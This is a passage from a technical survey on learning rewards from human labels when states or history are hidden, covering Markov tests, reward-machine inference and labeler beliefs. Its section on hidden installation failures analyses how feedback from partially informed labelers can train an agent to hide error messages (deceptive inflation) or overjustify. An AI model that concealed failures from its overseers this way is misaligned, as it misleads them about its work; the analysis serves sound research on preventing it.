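The labeler must be able to see whether the agent holds the key. Otherwise, a labeler who cares about the key has to guess from the agent's path, and would assume that agents that visited the zone have a key and the others don't. The scores for the four rows would then be 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same as those of a labeler who cares about the visit. Likewise, a labeler who cares about the visit may infer it from the key if they can see the key but not the earlier part of the episode. The designer should therefore show both facts, and ask labelers afterwards whether the agent had a key and where it had been.

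The most informative comparison is between an agent that only visited and an agent that only holds a key. A labeler who cares about the key prefers the second agent, a labeler who cares about the visit prefers the first, and a labeler who requires both is indifferent. If each agent spends one step in the treasure zone, the returns differ by 1 for the first two labelers, and a Bradley–Terry labeler picks the better agent 73% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to tell this rate from 50%, in a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, is about

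$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.73\times0.27}}{0.73-0.5}\right)^2\approx 35$$

Detecting a weaker preference of 60% would take about 194 comparisons. But if both agents stay in the treasure zone for ten steps, the labeler should choose the same way almost every time, and six identical choices in a row are significant at the 5% level. Waiting for such episodes to happen by accident would take much more data. If one agent in a hundred loses its key on the way, finding 35 of them takes about 3,500 episodes.

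Each labeler's choices need to be analyzed separately. If half the labelers care about the key and half care about the visit, the pooled rate is 50%, the same as for a group of indifferent labelers.

Roboticists have used targeted questions to resolve a similar ambiguity. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations, either because the person doesn't care about it or because they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of how much the person cares about a feature and how much they attend to it, so a low value of either has the same effect. The robot therefore names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations, which Merker and colleagues call a causal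 intervention.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot chooses pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in the uncertain features and tells the person to focus on those features. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing comparisons by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions.

The selection of pairs carries over well to the key task, but the instruction is riskier. Someone told to focus on the visit may reward it even if they would otherwise ignore it. It would be safer to make sure labelers notice both facts without suggesting that either should count.

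Even a clear result would apply only to the facts that the designer varied. If labelers reward the visit when the agent has no key, they may care about the past, or they may care about some other lasting effect of the visit, such as the agent having learned the layout of the building. We can conclude that the objective depends on history only if the two agents are in the same full state, as in the coin tosses that illustrated the preference axiom.

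### A test for hidden state in the dynamics

Some tests use no labels. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether earlier observations help predict the next one, given the current observation and action.

It combines two kinds of prediction. A forward learner predicts the next observation $O$ from the current observation and action $A$. A backward learner estimates an earlier observation and action from the pair that came right after them. If the process is Markov, the forward learner's errors are pure chance and have no connection with anything earlier. The product of the forward and backward errors then averages to zero:

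$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(g(O_{t+q})-\mathbb E[g(O_{t+q})\mid O_{t+q-1},A_{t+q-1}]\big)\big(h(O_t,A_t)-\mathbb E[h(O_t,A_t)\mid O_{t+1},A_{t+1}]\big)\Big]=0$$

The time gap between the two observations is $q$, which is at least 2. The functions $g$ and $h$ are sine and cosine waves with random frequencies. With enough waves, the test can detect changes in the whole distribution of the next observation, not just in its average.

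The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 100 random pairs of waves and split the trajectories into three groups.
2. For each group, train the forward and backward learners on the other two groups. Shi and colleagues use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.
3. On the group left out, multiply the forward and backward errors. Average the products over the three groups, for every pair of waves and several time gaps.
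4. Take the largest of these averages, scaled for the amount of data.
5. Simulate how large this maximum would be by chance, and reject the Markov property if the actual value is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

The expected product is zero if either learner is correct, so moderate errors in the random forests do little harm.

If the test rejects the Markov property, Shi and colleagues combine the last two observations and actions into one state and test again, then the last three, and so on. The number of steps at which the test stops rejecting is the order of the process. If the test still rejects with many steps combined, such as ten, they conclude that the process is a POMDP.

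They applied this to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each observation contained the average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise over one hour, and the action was the insulin dose. The p-values for the first four orders were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. At their 1% significance level, the data therefore fits a process of order four. They also learned a treatment policy for each order from one to ten and estimated its value on other patients. The fourth-order policy had the highest estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for a policy that used only the latest hour.

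Shi and colleagues simulated an agent that listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. Because the tiger's position is hidden, the problem is a POMDP. In almost all settings, their test of the Markov property rejected it in well over half of the simulations at the 10% significance level. When they added the tiger's true position to the observations, the rejection rate fell to about the expected false-alarm rate.

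Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends such tests for choosing how much history to include in the state, since too little can worsen the policy and too much adds noise. The survey also compares the 2020 test with a newer one by Zhou and colleagues, which uses a neural network to generate possible next observations. On the diabetes data, both tests choose order four at the 5% level, but Shi considers the newer test's p-values more reliable because the older test sometimes gives too many false alarms. The newer p-values are 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 for orders one to four, so at the original 1% level the newer test would have stopped by order three.

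These tests can reveal hidden state, but they can't show whether it affects the labels. Suppose a labeler scores the agent in the tiger problem only on how often it listens. The tiger's position still affects what the agent hears, so the test rejects the Markov property. But this labeler's reward depends only on the current action. Similarly, in the diabetes data, a doctor might judge each hour only by the current glucose level, although that level depends on what the patient ate several hours earlier.

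The test can also miss a hidden fact that matters to the labeler. The key in the original task is a spectator memory, so it doesn't affect the transitions and the test can't detect it. The same is true of any fact that only the labeler notices, such as a key visible on the agent's belt in the video. In Wu and colleagues' environment, however, the key determines whether the agent can enter the locked room, so an earlier visit to the key helps predict the next area, and the test could detect it.

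A designer with a score for every step could add the scores to the observations. Shi and colleagues suggest doing this with rewards when the action and the current and next observations don't determine the reward. The test could then reject the Markov property in the key task, but it would do so whether the labeler cared about the key or the visit. The designer can't use this method if the labels are scores for whole episodes.

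Failing to reject the Markov property is also weak evidence that the record is complete. Shi notes that some violations leave all the average products at zero, so these tests cannot detect them even with unlimited data.

A more recent method, from *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026), gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It first uses a random forest to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. A linear model then predicts the forest's errors, once from the current step alone and once with the two previous steps added. The score is the share of the linear model's squared error that the extra steps remove, with negative values set to 0.

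Mysore tested the score on 16 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, adding sensor noise that carried over from one step to the next. The score rose significantly with the strength of the carry-over in 7 combinations but fell in 8. In the simpler environments, the random forest had already learned the pattern that the second stage was meant to find. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the observations are complete. A high score, like the test of Shi and colleagues, provides no information about the labels.

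### Memory in an expert's behavior

Actions can reveal what someone is trying to achieve, even without labels. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from an expert's behavior. They know how the environment works and which events occur, but they don't observe any rewards or the machine's state.

Their main example is a robot that patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. In the same cell of the grid, the robot heads for B if it has just completed A, and for C if it has completed A and then B. Since the cell is the same, the robot must be keeping track of its progress. In symbols, let $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ be two sequences of events, $\pi(a\mid s,\sigma)$ the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ after $\sigma$, and $u(\sigma)$ the machine's state after $\sigma$. Then

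$$\pi(a\mid s,\sigma)\neq\pi(a\mid s,\sigma')\;\Rightarrow\;u(\sigma)\neq u(\sigma')$$

The expert's choice depends only on the environment state and the machine state, so if both are the same, the behavior must be the same.

Shehab and colleagues collect every pair of event sequences that lead to different behavior. They then use a logical constraint solver to search for the smallest machine that ends in different states for the two sequences in each pair. They prove that observing sequences of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ is enough. Here $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is a limit on the number of machine states. For 16 cells and 4 machine states the bound is 256 steps, but in practice sequences of 6 events were enough to recover the patrol machine, apart from the names of its states.

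The converse doesn't hold, because an expert can behave the same way after two pasts of very different value. In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in configuration a and then in b, without passing through a forbidden configuration d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every later step. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random, and the method can't tell success from failure by later behavior. With a limit of four machine states, the method found more than 1,000 machines that fit, and with a limit of three it found a machine smaller than the true one. A labeler who scored the episodes would have distinguished the two outcomes.

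The method attributes the expert's memory to the task only because it assumes that the recorded state is complete. In the original key task, an expert in the middle of the square goes to the key zone if it hasn't been there yet and to the treasure if it has. If the record contains only positions, the method would infer a two-state machine whether the expert is rewarded for holding the key or for visiting the zone. If the record also includes the key, an expert that starts with one can reveal the difference, because it goes straight to the treasure when the reward is for holding a key and to the key zone first when the reward is for the visit. This is the fourth row of the table above, with the expert's route in place of a label.

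*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* removes the assumption that the learner knows which events matter. Its algorithm also reduces the amount of data by choosing which histories to query. It keeps a set of machines that fit the data so far and looks for two trajectories that end in the same place, where about half the machines predict the same internal state after both and half predict different ones. It then checks how the expert would act after each trajectory. If the actions differ, the algorithm can discard the machines that predicted the same state.

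In one test, a warehouse robot had to move between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 candidate machines fit the initial data, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. When the algorithm compared the predictions of 100 candidates in each round, it reached the correct answer in all 15 trials by the time histories were 12 steps long. Choosing trajectories at random had not narrowed the set even at 20 steps. On the patrol task, the active method stored 292,000 pairs of trajectories, while an exhaustive search produced 414 million.

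The same principle favors comparing an agent that only visited with one that only holds a key, because the two explanations imply opposite results. But the active method chooses among trajectories that the environment can produce. Neither agent occurs in the original key task, so the designer would have to change the task first.

According to the paper's discussion, an agent may need memory mainly because it can't observe everything or because the task has stages. The method is designed to find task stages, and the researchers leave handling both cases together to future work. For now, a designer has to establish that the record is complete before using the expert's behavior as evidence of a history-dependent objective. Both papers also assume that the learner knows the exact probabilities of the expert's actions, which a finite set of demonstrations can only approximate.

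### Poor fit as a sign of a missing feature

Another group of methods starts from feedback that a robot can't explain. In experiments from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm to correct its movement. The robot's reward depends on a few features, such as the distance between the table and the cup it carries. If the person wants the arm to stay farther from their body but the robot has no feature for that, it may wrongly infer that the person wants it to move closer to the table.

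To avoid this, the robot estimates how efficient the push was as a way of changing the features it knows about:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{m}{2\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and $m$ is the number of joints the person can push against. Suppose the arm has seven joints and the push has a squared size of 10. If the weakest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5 and the push makes sense as a correction of a known feature. If its squared size is 2 instead, $\hat\beta$ is 0.44 and the person was probably trying to change something else.

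Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature of a robot arm's movement. They calculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot knew about only some of the features. The estimate was significantly higher when these included the feature the person was correcting. This is good evidence that the method can detect a missing feature when the researchers have removed one. The experiment doesn't show how often a low $\hat\beta$ has some other cause, because every correction concerned a feature of the current state.

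In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), a robot treats a low $\hat\beta$ as a signal to ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a safe distance away. A neural network learns the feature from these movements, and the robot adds it to the reward. The extended version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), states the underlying assumption as a formula in which the reward for a trajectory is the sum of rewards for the features at each step.

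A history-dependent objective can produce a low $\hat\beta$ too. Suppose a person wants the robot to show them each cup before putting it away. They push the arm back toward themselves whenever it skips this step, and leave it alone otherwise. The arm and the cup can be in the same position in both cases, so no feature of the current state explains why the person pushed in only one. The robot would conclude that a feature is missing and ask for a demonstration that starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. The person can't give one, because once the robot has shown the cup, no movement of the arm can undo that. If they try anyway, the network may learn something irrelevant, such as the distance from the person's face.

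Clumsy pushes and a poor model of how people give corrections can also lower $\hat\beta$, so a low value is a reason to investigate. The robot's next question should allow for more than one answer, for example by asking whether the person is reacting to something about the current situation or to something that happened earlier.

### Assumptions and outcomes

None of these methods answers the question alone, but they work well together. For example, a designer could check labeler agreement to see whether the record lacks something, then identify the missing fact and vary it in a four-case test.

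| Test | Main assumption | A positive result supports | A negative result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of ordinary episodes | The record determines the hidden fact | Neither explanation over the other | Neither explanation over the other |
| Agreement between labelers, adapted from Alur and colleagues | Labelers saw the same episode and made independent errors, and the comparison holds the record fixed | The record lacks a present fact or a past event that affects the labels | Labelers use only the record, or missed the unrecorded fact |
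| Four cases: change the key, keep the visit fixed | The labeler sees both the key and the visit | The labeler cares about the present fact | The key doesn't matter in the cases tested |
| Four cases: change the visit, keep the key fixed | The rest of the full state is the same | A history-dependent objective | The visit mattered only as evidence about the key, if the key does matter |
| Markov test of Shi and colleagues | Enough data and accurate learners | Earlier observations help to predict later ones, whether or not labelers care | No detectable hidden state in the dynamics, though a spectator memory may still affect the labels |
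| Different behavior in the same state, from Shehab and colleagues | The recorded state is complete, and the expert acts optimally | The expert's task requires memory | Past events don't affect the expert's choices, though they may affect the value of the episode |
| Low $\hat\beta$ in the method of Bobu and colleagues | The reward is a sum over features of each step | A missing feature, a history-dependent objective or noisy corrections | The known features explain this correction |

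## When the labeler must infer what happened

A labeler can miss part of the state too. They may see a robot from only one camera angle, or see only a log of a software agent's output. They judge what they think happened, based on clues spread over the episode. Their labels can then depend on the past even if they care only about the present and the record contains the full state.

### Two clues about one fact

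Suppose an agent repairs machines, and the labeler cares only whether each machine works at the end. Repairs succeed 20% of the time. The labeler can't test the machine but gets two clues, first a sound during the repair and later an indicator light. Each clue is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. A working machine is worth 1 and a broken one 0, so the labeler's score is the probability that the repair succeeded.

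The odds of success start at 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, each good clue multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each bad clue divides them by 4.

| Clues | Odds of success | Belief and score |
|---|---|---|
| Two good | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| One good and one bad, in either order | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| Two bad | 1 to 64 | 0.015 |

No sum of separate clue values fits these scores. Let the first clue be worth $g_1$ if good and $b_1$ if bad, and the second $g_2$ or $b_2$. Then

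$$(g_1+g_2)+(b_1+b_2)=(g_1+b_2)+(b_1+g_2)$$

The left side should be 0.80 + 0.015 = 0.815, but the right side should be 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. A good light raises the score by 0.30 after a good sound and by only 0.14 after a bad one, so its value depends on what came before. Each good clue does add the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, but a standard reward model can't use this because it adds up step rewards to get the return itself. The pattern doesn't prove that the labeler is inferring anything, because someone who liked seeing two good signs together could give the same scores.

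Here, a reward model still needs the past to predict the labels, even when the hidden fact is stored. Suppose the system tests every machine and stores the result, but the labeler doesn't see it. The labeler gives successful repairs an average score of 0.58 and failed ones 0.11, with wide variation in both groups. To predict that variation, a model needs the clues the labeler saw. But a model that reads only the test result always ranks successful repairs above failed ones, as the labeler wants.

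### The return inferred from observations

Lang and colleagues analyze this problem for comparison labels. After seeing a sequence of observations $o$, the labeler has a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about which sequence of states $s$ produced it. The belief matrix $\mathbf B$ collects these probabilities, with one row for each observation sequence and one column for each state sequence. Multiplying it by the list of true returns $G$ gives the expected return that the labeler assigns to each observation sequence:

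$$(\mathbf B G)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

The labeler makes Bradley–Terry choices based on these expected returns, while the learner assumes that the labeler saw the states. If each state sequence always produces the same observations $O(s)$, unlimited comparisons lead the learner to

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=(\mathbf B G)(O(s))$$

up to an added constant. An agent trained on this return maximizes its average, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true average return $J$. It learns to produce episodes that the labeler believes are good.

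The belief in Zolnouri and Cayci's method is the learner's estimate of the hidden state, whereas $\mathbf B$ describes the labeler and can be any set of probabilities, right or wrong. Even a labeler whose beliefs are accurate at first can misjudge what happened once training changes the agent. Suppose the repair agent learns to switch the indicator light on after every repair. If the labeler still treats the light as 80% accurate, the average score rises from 0.20 to 0.39, although no more machines work. Lang and colleagues point out that $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ if the labeler always knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic.

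A labeler can partly correct for such behavior. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models an evaluator with some private information who compares answers from an informed system and an uninformed one. When both answers fit what the evaluator knows, they pick the more extreme one because it is less likely to be sycophantic.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the software example of Lang and colleagues, the labeler sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it. Let a failed installation be worth −5 and an untouched system 0. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the agent either didn't attempt it or hid a failure. A labeler who thinks that silence means an untouched system 90% of the time gives both cases the same score:

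$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times(-5)=-0.5$$

A failure with a visible error message scores −5. Hiding the message therefore gains the agent 4.5, even though the system is just as broken. An agent that leaves the system alone loses 0.5, because its log looks the same as one with a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues measure the two kinds of mistake separately:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

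The overestimation error $E^+$ is 4.5 for the hidden failure, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is 0.5 for the untouched system. Write $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the averages over all the episodes that a policy produces. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if both $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher,
- overjustification if both $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are lower.

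Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could summarize the past week in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the advisor is better informed but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem compares a policy that is truly optimal but doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$ with one that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly optimal. If the observations are deterministic, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that, for any policy,

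$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

Moving from the first policy to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side rises. Then either $\bar E^+$ must rise or $\bar E^-$ must fall. A rise in $\bar E^+$ is deceptive inflation because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ is overjustification because $J$ has fallen.

The theorem doesn't cover every case of hiding. If a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one, an agent that attempts the installation loses no true return by hiding errors, so the hiding policy may be optimal. Lang and colleagues therefore allow an extra penalty for hiding.

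In the full example, the agent first installs a driver for a reward of 1, and can then try to install a second package for a reward of 10 if it succeeds. A visible failure gives a reward of −5, and a hidden failure gives −6 because of an added penalty of 1. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of success. The table shows the average true return of three policies and their average return as judged by two labelers. The trusting labeler thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means a hidden failure, and the suspicious one puts the chance at 90%.

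| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | Judged by the trusting labeler | Judged by the suspicious labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.00 | 0.40 | −4.40 |
| tries the package and shows errors | −2.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| tries the package and hides errors | −3.40 | 1.46 | −2.86 |

The agent should stop, but neither labeler's feedback leads to that. The trusting labeler's feedback favors hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. To the suspicious labeler, stopping looks too much like a hidden failure, so their feedback favors a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is overjustification.

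Changing the labeler's suspicion wouldn't help, because an agent that hides errors produces either the same log as an agent that stops or a visible success, so it always looks better on average. If the chance of success is above one third, the best policy is to attempt the installation and show any errors. The learner then finds this policy only if the labeler's suspicion is above 5/6. In simulations with a programmed labeler and a 50% chance of success, the learned policy changed exactly where predicted.

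### What remains uncertain when the belief is known

A learner that knew $\mathbf B$ could look for a return function whose averages under the labeler's beliefs reproduce the choices. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all the choice probabilities exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

Here $c$ is a constant. The set $\ker\mathbf B$ contains the changes to the return that average to zero under every belief the labeler might form, so they leave the choices unchanged. The set $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the returns that some Markov reward can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the ambiguity.

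The driver example has such an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose the labeler thinks the agent turned them off in 20% of successful installations. The labels then determine only the average value of success, which is 10. A reward of 10 for both kinds of success fits the labels, but so do rewards of 50 for success with error messages off and 0 for success with them on, because $0.2\times50+0.8\times0=10$. An agent trained on the second pair would turn off error messages if success were at all likely.

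In another example, the ambiguity disappears. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then install a package called NumPy. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, so it leaves the same log as stopping after Python. The labels again give only an average of the two returns. But the learner can work out the return for stopping from three episodes with unmistakable logs:

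$$G(\text{Python, stop})=G(\text{Python, failure})-\big[G(\text{failure})-G(\text{stop at once})\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the value of a failed NumPy installation relative to doing nothing. If we subtract it from the return for "Python, then failure", we get the return for stopping after Python. We can then use the average to find the return for a silent success.

This calculation requires a Markov reward. A labeler with a history-dependent objective might mind a failure more after Python has installed correctly than at the start. The equation would then be wrong, and the labels would again determine only the average. In the theorem, the restriction to $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ would disappear, so every change in $\ker\mathbf B$ would be possible. A learner that allows for history-dependent objectives therefore needs more information to make up for what the labeler couldn't see.

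Lang and colleagues compared a standard learner with one that was given $\mathbf B$ in four versions of these examples, using the exact choice probabilities of a programmed labeler. The standard learner chose the wrong policy in all four. The learner given $\mathbf B$ chose the right policy in three and failed in the other because of the remaining ambiguity. They attribute one of its successes to luck, because the theory predicts an ambiguity there too.

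When there is no ambiguity, small errors in $\mathbf B$ cause only small errors in the return. Specifying the matrix at all is harder, since nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem as a lower bound on how much the evaluation error must favor a worse policy for that policy to look best. They also object that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks.

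### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the labeler's belief simpler to describe. They assume that people judge an episode by a limited number of features. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the list of true feature strengths in trajectory $\xi$, $\epsilon(o)$ the strengths that the labeler believes are present after seeing $o$, and $w$ the value of each feature to the labeler. The true return and the labeler's score are then

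$$G(\xi)=\lambda(\xi)\cdot w,\qquad G_{O}(o)=\epsilon(o)\cdot w$$

In one of their examples, a person scores four blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a vulnerability, but the person doesn't notice it. The person therefore believes that none of the blocks has one, so the scores contain no information about how bad a vulnerability would be. A learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are good. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the person notices removes the ambiguity, although the person still misses the first one. The learner can interpret the mistaken score correctly because it has information about what the person believed.

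In general, the feedback determines the return if the true feature list of every possible trajectory is a weighted combination of the lists the labeler believed. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete.

A feature can describe a whole trajectory, such as whether the robot asked before it entered, and the return doesn't have to come from a Markov reward. The method can therefore represent both a hidden fact and a history-dependent objective, but someone has to choose the features. Lang and Forré acknowledge that many belief models can represent the same return and feedback, including a trivial one whose only feature is "goodness". They suggest using large pretrained models to supply the features and the labeler's beliefs about them, but they haven't tested this.

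### Believing a clean log or liking one

Features make it easier to compare two people who both prefer a clean log. The first cares whether the installation works and treats the log as evidence of that. The second wants a clean log for its own sake and doesn't care about the installation. Suppose a broken installation is worth −5 to the first person and a visible error is worth −4.5 to the second.

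| What the labeler sees | Believed chance that the installation is broken | First person's score | Second person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 10% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Log with an error | 100% | −5 | −4.5 |
| Clean log and a test showing a broken installation | 100% | −5 | 0 |

Both people value the clean log 4.5 more than the log with an error, so under the Bradley–Terry model both choose it about 99% of the time, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. The test result in the last row does, because the first person prefers a clean log without the failed test about 99% of the time, while the second is indifferent. With this third observation, the belief model is complete in Lang and Forré's sense. The distinction matters because an agent that hides errors misleads the first person but gives the second what they want.

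The labeler in the NumPy example both infers success or failure from the log and dislikes long logs. If this labeler thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, the standard learner has the agent print a long log as proof of success.

The second person may care only how the log looks now, which a Markov reward can express. Or they may want a run in which no error ever appears, which is a history-dependent objective. To find out which, a designer could show them an agent that deletes an error message from the log. The deletion would satisfy them if they care only about the current log, but not if they want a run without errors.

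The test works because it fixes what the labeler believes, so any remaining difference in choices reflects what the labeler values. Researchers can also hold values fixed to measure beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their chances of winning with different serves. This was possible because the researchers could reasonably assume that a server simply wants to win the game. Similarly, if a labeler gives 0 to systems known to be untouched and −5 to installations known to be broken, a score of −0.5 for a silent log implies that the labeler sees a 10% chance of a hidden failure.

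An even split between the options is harder to interpret. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the options may be nearly equal in value or the labeler may not have been paying attention. Someone who overlooked the failed test would seem as indifferent to it as the second person. The designer should therefore check what labelers noticed, as in the four-case test.

### Beliefs about the agent

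Labelers may also have to guess what will happen later. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the problem Lang and colleagues study from one in which people misjudge the later consequences of an interaction with an AI system.

Labelers can also guess at the agent's ability. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people compare actions partly by how well they expect the agent to act afterwards. Suppose a safe road is worth 0, and a cliff road is worth +1 if the agent drives it well and −1 if it doesn't. A labeler who expects the agent to fail 20% of the time values the cliff road at 0.6, while one who expects it to fail 70% of the time values it at −0.4. They disagree about which road the agent should take, even if they share an objective and saw the same clip.

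Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real labels. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

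After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each of the three groups. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence. The groups differed significantly ($p=0.033$). People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving ($p=0.015$ after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse.

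The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others ($p=0.229$ and $p=0.847$), so it isn't clear which video changed people's preferences. Restricting the analysis to confident answers is also a weakness, because the videos may have affected people's confidence as well as their choices. Seeing a crash may also make people care more about safety in general, without changing what they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. They asked the people who had seen a video which skills the car should learn, and a language model rated the crash group's answers as less favorable about the car's safety.

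They also trained agents on simulated labels in a small grid with cliffs. Each agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and the labeler assumed a rate that could be right or wrong. At three of the four rates, the agent did best when the labeler's assumption was correct. Agents that acted randomly half the time had an average return of −7.36 when the labeler assumed the correct rate and −8.45 when the labeler assumed no random actions.

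In the human study, the video influenced the labels but wasn't part of the clips people compared, so a reward model given the complete history of both clips would still have no information about it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers a representative sample of the agent's current behavior before they make comparisons. Designers who also record what each labeler saw and when can later check whether changes in the labels follow changes in what labelers knew about the agent.

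## Does the difference change how the reward and agent should be built?

The difference affects the design whenever the agent will work under conditions unlike those in the training data. If the record is missing a fact about the present, the designer can add a sensor, let the agent ask or look, or have the system keep a belief about that fact. If the labeler cares about past events, the system needs a reliable memory of them, and better information about the present can't replace it.

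### A key site that runs out

A version of the key task could have two key sites. An episode lasts 100 steps, and each step in the treasure zone is worth 1 if the agent has a key. The route through the near site takes 30 steps, which leaves 70 for the treasure zone. The route through the far site takes 60, which leaves 40. During training, the near site always has a key, and every successful agent gets its key there. In deployment, the near site has a key only 20% of the time, while the far site always has one.

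The record contains positions but not the key. In the training data, a visit to the near site predicts the labels perfectly, so a reward model may learn that rule. The table compares its predictions with the true average returns in deployment.

| Route | Prediction of the learned rule | True return if the key matters | True return if the visit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near site | 70 | 0.2 × 70 = 14 | 70 |
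| Far site | 0 | 40 | 0 |

If the labeler cares about the key, an agent that follows the learned rule loses an average of 26 per episode. In four out of five episodes, it stands at the treasure without a key while the reward model scores every step as a success. But if the near site is a checkpoint that the labeler wants the agent to pass through, the prediction of 70 is correct.

The opposite mistake loses more here. Suppose the labeler wanted the visit itself, but the designer installs a key sensor and rewards the agent for holding a key. The agent then takes the far route and arrives with a key, so the labeler gets none of the available 70.

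When the key is what matters, the expected reward is again an average. The reward $R(x_t,k)$ at position $x_t$ is averaged over whether the agent has a key, using the probability $P(k\mid h_t)$ given the recorded history $h_t$. $R$ describes what the labeler values, and $P$ describes how the world works. Deployment lowers the probability of a key after a visit to the near site from 1 to 0.2 but leaves $R$ unchanged, so a designer who models the two separately only has to correct that probability, which requires no new labels. The near route is better only if the site has a key more than 40/70, or 57%, of the time. Ten inspections would usually be enough to decide, because at a true rate of 20% the chance of finding a key on six or more of them is 0.6%.

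A network that maps histories directly to labels learns only the combined result, so the designer can't correct $P$ alone. If the visit itself is the aim, the record already determines the reward, so there is no probability to correct.

### Looking before acting

An agent that needs a key can also gain by finding out whether the near site has one. If it learns this at the start, it can take the near route when there is a key and the far route otherwise, for an average return of

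$$0.2\times70+0.8\times40=46$$

Without the information, the agent's best option is the far route, which yields 40. The information is therefore worth 6, so asking a question is worthwhile if it takes fewer than six steps.

An unreliable answer may be worth nothing. If a report about the site is right 80% of the time, a positive report raises the chance of a key from 20% to 50%. The near route is then worth 35, so the agent should take the far route whether the report is positive or negative. With 90% accuracy, a positive report raises the chance to 69%, and the average return becomes 42.2.

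The agent could also check the near site first. If that site is almost on the way to the far one, an agent that finds it empty might still have 35 steps left for the treasure after the detour. This strategy would then yield 14 + 28 = 42 on average. It works only if the agent can tell whether it has found a key, so both the agent and the reward model need the sensor reading.

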